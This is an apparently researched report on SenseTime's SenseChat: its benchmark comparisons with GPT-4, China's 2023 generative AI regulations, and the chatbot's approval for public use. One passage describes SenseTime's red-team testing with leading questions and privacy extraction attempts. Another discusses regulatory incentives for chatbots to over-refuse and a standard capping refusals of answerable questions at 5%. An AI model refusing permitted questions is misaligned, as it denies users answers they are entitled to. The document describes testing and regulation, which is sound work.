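SenseChat did well on C-Eval, a set of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. A mid-2023 copy of the C-Eval *Leaderboard* ranks it third, with 66.1, just behind GPT-4 with 68.7. The gap was wider on the hard questions, at 45.1 to 54.9. The C-Eval team ran the GPT-4 test itself, but someone outside the team submitted SenseChat's result, so the test was only partly independent. The entry is dated 20 June, between the first two public versions of SenseChat, so it is unclear which version was tested.

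The Xinhua Institute, a think tank of China's state news agency, compared chatbots in 2023. It ranked Baidu's Ernie Bot first among the Chinese chatbots, ahead of SenseChat, but behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu's Ernie Bot tops Chinese large language model rankings*. SenseChat must therefore have trailed GPT-3.5 as well. This is better evidence than SenseTime's own list because the company did not choose the questions, and it contradicts the idea that SenseTime had already overtaken ChatGPT, at least for the version the institute tested.

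### Whose models SenseMirage used

SenseTime described the model behind SenseMirage as its own. It said the first version had 800 million parameters and entered internal testing in January 2023. The version it presented in April had 1.4 billion, which Wang had rounded to 1 billion, and the July version had 7 billion. SenseTime said the July version beat Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 on a standard image test, though both dated from 2022.

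When Xinmin Evening News ran a picture contest with SenseTime in July 2023, it reported that SenseMirage users could also import third-party open-source models with one click. They could then train these models further on a few pictures, using the method SenseTime had demonstrated at the launch. This method, called LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters.

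A good picture from SenseMirage is therefore weak evidence that SenseTime's own model is good, unless the user says which model made it. Rival developers could compare the models fairly by giving each the same prompts, without imported models or extra training.

### From SenseNova 4.0 to the open models of 2026

SenseTime kept comparing its models with OpenAI's newest ones. When it released SenseNova 4.0 in February 2024, SenseTime (2024) called the new SenseChat "neck-and-neck with GPT-4". It reported a HumanEval score of 75.6% (124 problems), compared with 74.4% (122 problems) for GPT-4. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but SenseChat's rise from 66 problems to 124 in ten months was a large improvement, even if some of it came from answers in the training data. GPT-4's score was also higher than the 67.0% OpenAI had reported a year earlier, so scores depend on the model version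 and test method.

SenseTime's Chinese and English claims also differed for SenseNova 5.0 in April 2024. In Chinese, SenseTime said that the model's performance 对标 GPT-4 Turbo, meaning that it was comparable to GPT-4 Turbo or aimed at the same level. The English text on the same page uses "on par with" in the title, "outperforms" in a heading and "matching or surpassing" further down. A separate English release (SenseTime, 2024) left out the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. Investors bid up the shares the next day and could have read any of these versions.

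ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* examined SenseTime's reported MMLU scores of 84.76 for its own model and 83.61 for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had reported 86.4 for GPT-4. SenseTime replied that it had used OpenCompass's open-source test code, and ChinaTalk confirmed that GPT-4 Turbo scores 83.61 there. The reply is reasonable, because a fair comparison needs the same method for both models, and OpenAI's figure was for the earlier GPT-4. It also means SenseTime's lead of about one point depended on the choice of method.

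Results on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, gave some support to SenseTime's claims. The new SenseChat scored 80.03 and GPT-4 Turbo 79.13 on about 2,200 questions in Chinese. But SenseChat was well behind on coding, where SenseTime had claimed a lead on HumanEval. ChinaTalk points out that a test in Chinese should favour Chinese models.

SenseNova V6 followed in April 2025 with more than 600 billion parameters, over three times the 180 billion of the first SenseChat. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because V6 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. SenseTime (2025) claimed that V6 analysed data better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and reasoned better than OpenAI's o1. It attributed the reasoning result to "independent evaluations" without naming the evaluators. In the announcement's title, SenseTime made the narrower claim that V6 was China's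 most advanced multimodal model, meaning one that handles images and other media as well as text.

By November 2026 SenseTime's numbered series had reached SenseNova 6.8 Flash, and the company had begun to give some models away. In August it released SenseNova U1.5 Lite, an 8-billion-parameter model that can interpret, generate and edit images, as TechNode reported. It is much smaller than V6 and closer to the computer vision work on which SenseTime built its business than to its competition with GPT-4. Anyone can download it, count its parameters and test it on their own questions, which nobody outside SenseTime could do with the first SenseChat.

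## How SenseChat was approved for public use

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day after SenseTime presented SenseChat. One analysis by Han Kun Law Offices dates the draft to 10 April, but the firm's comparison of the draft and final texts gives 11 April, as does SenseTime. For the next four and a half months, SenseTime offered the chatbot only to clients and invited testers.

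### From the draft to the Interim Measures

Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC took comments until 10 May and approved a final text on 23 May. The CAC and six other agencies, including the ministries of industry, science and public security, issued the Interim Measures on 10 July. The rules took effect on 15 August and were considerably easier on companies than the draft.

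| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
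| Identity of users | Users must give their real identity | Providers must sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, retrain the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before it opens | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
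| Penalties | Suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension, with fines only under other laws |

The change on accuracy mattered most for a product like SenseChat. A language model produces likely text, and no developer in 2023 could guarantee that all of it would be true, so every public chatbot in China would have broken the draft rules. Sun and Zeng argue that developers could not guarantee the accuracy of training data either, because it comes largely from the internet and there is too much of it to verify.

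Removing the fines made less difference, because the maximum of 100,000 yuan was trivial for a company that had spent 4 billion yuan on research the year before. The final rules kept suspension, which was the more serious threat.

Sun and Zeng name SenseTime, Baidu, Xiaomi, Megvii and others as companies whose comments seem to have influenced the changes. Their evidence is that companies criticised parts of the draft in public and the CAC then softened the text. That makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show which changes SenseTime asked for.

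### What a public chatbot had to do

Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) covers public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The Interim Measures do not define this phrase, so lawyers at Han Kun referred to a 2018 rule that lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and livestreams as examples, and advised clients to interpret the phrase broadly. A service could qualify simply because anyone could use it, so a general chatbot such as SenseChat almost certainly did.

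A company offering such a service first had to carry out its own security assessment and was responsible for the result. According to Han Kun, the assessment covered the company's staff and internal rules, its data security, how it managed user accounts and how it checked content. Companies normally submitted the report through a website run by the police, and the industry ministry sometimes wanted a separate assessment. The government had not yet issued detailed instructions for generative AI, so Han Kun based this description on what companies were already doing.

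The company also had to file its algorithm with the CAC. It first entered its own details in an online system. Once the CAC accepted them, the company described the algorithm and the product. The two most important documents were a statement of how the company managed algorithm security and a report assessing the algorithm's risks. The CAC had 30 working days to respond, but in practice it often asked for more material, and the process took two to three months.

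SenseTime won approval in about seven weeks if it started the process when the CAC published the final rules on 13 July. It may well have started earlier, because China already had filing rules for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated or AI-altered media.

Filing an algorithm with the CAC was apparently not enough to open a chatbot to the public. TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reported that the CAC published its first list of deep synthesis algorithms on 20 June, with 41 entries from companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The list included Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023), but Baidu kept the chatbot invite-only for another ten weeks.

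A later guide from the Guangzhou city government distinguishes the algorithm filing from a "large model filing", which a company makes with the CAC's provincial office. That office passes the application to the national CAC, which gives the service a number and publishes it. The press usually calls this step approval.

#### Rules on content

Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, and content that damages the national image. It also bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, as well as violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information". Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

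These duties continue after a chatbot opens to the public. If SenseTime found illegal output, it had to stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If it found someone using SenseChat illegally, it had to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep a record and report the case. Officials could inspect the service and require SenseTime to explain where its training data came from and how people had labelled it.

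Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content. Sun and Zeng find this unclear, because a chatbot's provider doesn't choose what to write about the way a newspaper does. The chatbot writes in response to a user's request, but the provider is responsible for the text.

### The months of invited testing

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. In another analysis, Han Kun welcomed this exemption because it spared developers much of the paperwork while they were still building a model, and let businesses use AI internally with less legal worry. The exemption also fits the purpose of Article 17, since a model that only its developers can use has little effect on public opinion.

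SenseChat came close to this exemption because SenseTime served clients and invited testers, but it did not clearly qualify. Han Kun's lawyers warned that a test version could count as public once enough people were using it. Selling only to businesses did not guarantee an exemption either, because a client could put the model into a customer service bot that the public used.

The Interim Measures' exemption for non-public services applied to SenseChat for only 16 days, from 15 August, when the measures took effect, until SenseChat opened to the public on 31 August. The deep synthesis rules were already in force before then, and Sun and Zeng note that they have no such exemption. On 31 July a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, telling their developers that they lacked the permits the deep synthesis rules required.

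SenseTime kept changing the product while it waited for approval. It updated SenseChat to version 2.0 in July, so the chatbot that went through the filing was probably quite different from the one Xu Li had demonstrated in April.

### SenseTime's own safety tests

SenseTime described how it tested SenseChat in its AI ethics report of July 2023, written with a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The tests covered four areas:

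- **Accuracy:** People scored SenseChat's answers for overall quality, relevance, readability, expertise and how human they sounded. They also looked for factual errors, faulty logic and answers that missed the question.
- **Robustness:** Testers replaced words with synonyms, added irrelevant text or asked leading questions, then checked whether the answers stayed consistent.
- **Political and ethical sensitivity:** Testers used leading questions to try to draw out unacceptable answers.
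- **Privacy:** Testers tried to make the model reveal personal information.

SenseTime tested its image generator, SenseMirage, in similar ways. To check privacy, it entered descriptions from the training data and looked for pictures that duplicated the originals. Image models can memorise photographs from their training data and reproduce them.

The company concluded that its models handled risks rather well compared with the main competing models worldwide. It did not name those models or say how many questions it asked or how often SenseChat failed. It gave the results only to selected parties, "for security reasons". There is a fair case for keeping the test questions secret, since a list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them. The case for withholding the failure rates is much weaker, because publishing them would not reveal the prompts.

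The description is still a useful guide to what SenseTime thought it had to control. The tests covered political sensitivity as well as ethics, but the report doesn't define a good answer to a political question. A chatbot could do well by answering carefully, repeating the official position or refusing to answer, and each would give users a very different product.

SenseTime fed the test results back into the model's training, and used filters and some human review to check both what users typed and what SenseChat wrote. It also said it labelled AI-generated content and added hidden watermarks that could identify the source.

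### 31 August 2023

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public at around 11 p.m. on 30 August, according to KrASIA, and SenseTime soon did the same with SenseChat. Jiang reported in *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* that Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu AI and Baichuan had all dropped the "invite-only" or "beta testing" labels from their chatbots by early on 31 August. People could use SenseChat on its website or download it from Chinese app stores, and registration was free, according to Yicai Global. In a Reuters story carried by Dawn (2023), a SenseTime spokesperson called it "fully available to serve all users".

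News reports gave different totals because they were counting different things. Four companies opened chatbots to the public that day. Eight organisations were on the list in Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, five of them in Beijing and three in Shanghai:

| City | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Beijing | Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Baichuan, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
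| Shanghai | SenseTime, MiniMax, Shanghai AI Laboratory |

Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* and the Chinese media that Reuters cited both put the total at 11. The 11 included Tencent, which is based in Shenzhen and isn't among the eight. The shorter list most likely covers only companies from Beijing and Shanghai, while the longer one adds companies from elsewhere.

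The Shanghai group also included Shanghai AI Laboratory, SenseTime's partner on InternLM, and MiniMax, a new competitor founded by former SenseTime vice president Yan Junjie. Alibaba, which had shown its chatbot a few days before SenseTime, had to wait for approval. It told Reuters that it had completed its filings and expected the regulator to publish a list within the week.

The CAC first published its national list of filed services on 2 April 2024. According to DataGuidance's *China*, the list gives each model's name, company, location and registration number. SenseTime's entry is the best source for what the company filed, because press accounts from August 2023 disagree. Yicai Global names SenseChat, while Pandaily names the "RiRiXin" model, which is SenseNova. The difference matters because a filing for SenseNova might also cover SenseMirage.

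### Approval or filing

The Chinese term for the step is 备案, which means putting something on record. Chinese law distinguishes this from a licence, as do the Interim Measures, which mention licences separately in Article 23 for cases where another law requires one. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 refers to, allow companies to file a service's algorithm up to ten working days after the service starts. That wording makes filing sound like a notice that a company sends to the regulator.

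In practice, companies waited for permission. Yicai Global reported that almost 80 large models had come out in China by the end of August, but that only small groups could test them until the regulator cleared them. Reuters likewise wrote that companies needed clearance before a mass-market release. Four companies opened their chatbots within hours of the news, which is hard to explain if they had been free to open them earlier.

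"Filing" is therefore the correct legal name, but "approval" better describes what happened to SenseChat. Journalists still use both terms. When the CAC's total reached 346 services, TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) reported both that the regulator had given them the green light and that it had completed their registration.

The CAC checked whether SenseTime had adequate security and could keep forbidden content out of SenseChat's answers. Its approval was not a judgement of quality, and did not certify that SenseChat could write good code or match GPT-4. The batch described the following January in TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) shows this, because it included a tool for rewriting CVs and a question-and-answer bot for a shopping site, neither of which had to be good at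 mathematics.

#### The regulator's aims and the criticism

The CAC's stated aims are to promote the "healthy development" of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. Article 3 calls for development and security to be given equal weight. The final version is softer than the draft, which suggests that the commitment to developers was sincere. Sun and Zeng point to three new articles that encourage innovation, shared computing resources and cooperation between companies.

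Critics concentrated on censorship. DW's *China* (2023) wrote on the day of the launches that the chatbots would face "extreme censorship on certain topics", and gave the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 as an example. The wording of Article 4 supports this criticism. Its ban on inciting terrorism has close equivalents in many countries, but its ban on damaging the national image can cover an accurate answer about something the government did. SenseTime also faced suspension if SenseChat answered too freely, with no comparable penalty for refusing too often, so it had a strong incentive to make SenseChat refuse.

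Chinese chatbots may have lost some users because of the controls. Jiang found people who were content to keep using ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which bypass China's internet blocks. But OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, and Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, so for most people SenseChat's main competitors were other Chinese chatbots under the same restrictions. Kai Wang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that the first companies approved could improve their products faster than the rest.

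### How the system has grown

The advantage of being in the first batch did not last long. A second batch of 11 models followed in November 2023, according to TMTPost, and the January batch added 14 more. By August 2024 the CAC had cleared more than 180 models, and one of its vice ministers said the services had 564 million registered users, as TechNode reported. The number of individual users was probably lower, since one person can register with several chatbots.

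The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC reached 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The pace has since increased from about 20 a month in 2024 to 30 a month in the first four months of 2026. The CAC added 48 services in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and another 72 in March and April.

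A developer whose app uses another company's model now only has to register the app with the local office of the CAC, provided the model has already been filed. China Daily reported in 2025 that apps must also display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The simpler process benefits SenseTime as a supplier, because clients can build public products on its filed models without filing models of their own.

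According to Mok (2024), Shanghai, where SenseTime filed, issued its own instructions for applicants on 30 April 2024 in the *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counted 60 filed models in the city in its report for 2024 and 137 a year later. TechNode reported that Shanghai's list of completed registrations reached 211 services on 3 August 2026. That figure may refer to apps on the simpler route, in which case it would not include the filed models.

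The government has also filled in details about labelling AI-generated content that were missing when SenseTime applied. The national committee for information security standards circulated a draft labelling guide on 7 August 2023, according to Han Kun's list of that month's new rules. Binding rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in the file's data. SenseTime said in 2023 that it was already using two similar kinds of label.

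In February 2024 the same committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which made the security assessment more like an exam. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot can no longer pass by refusing to discuss politics altogether.
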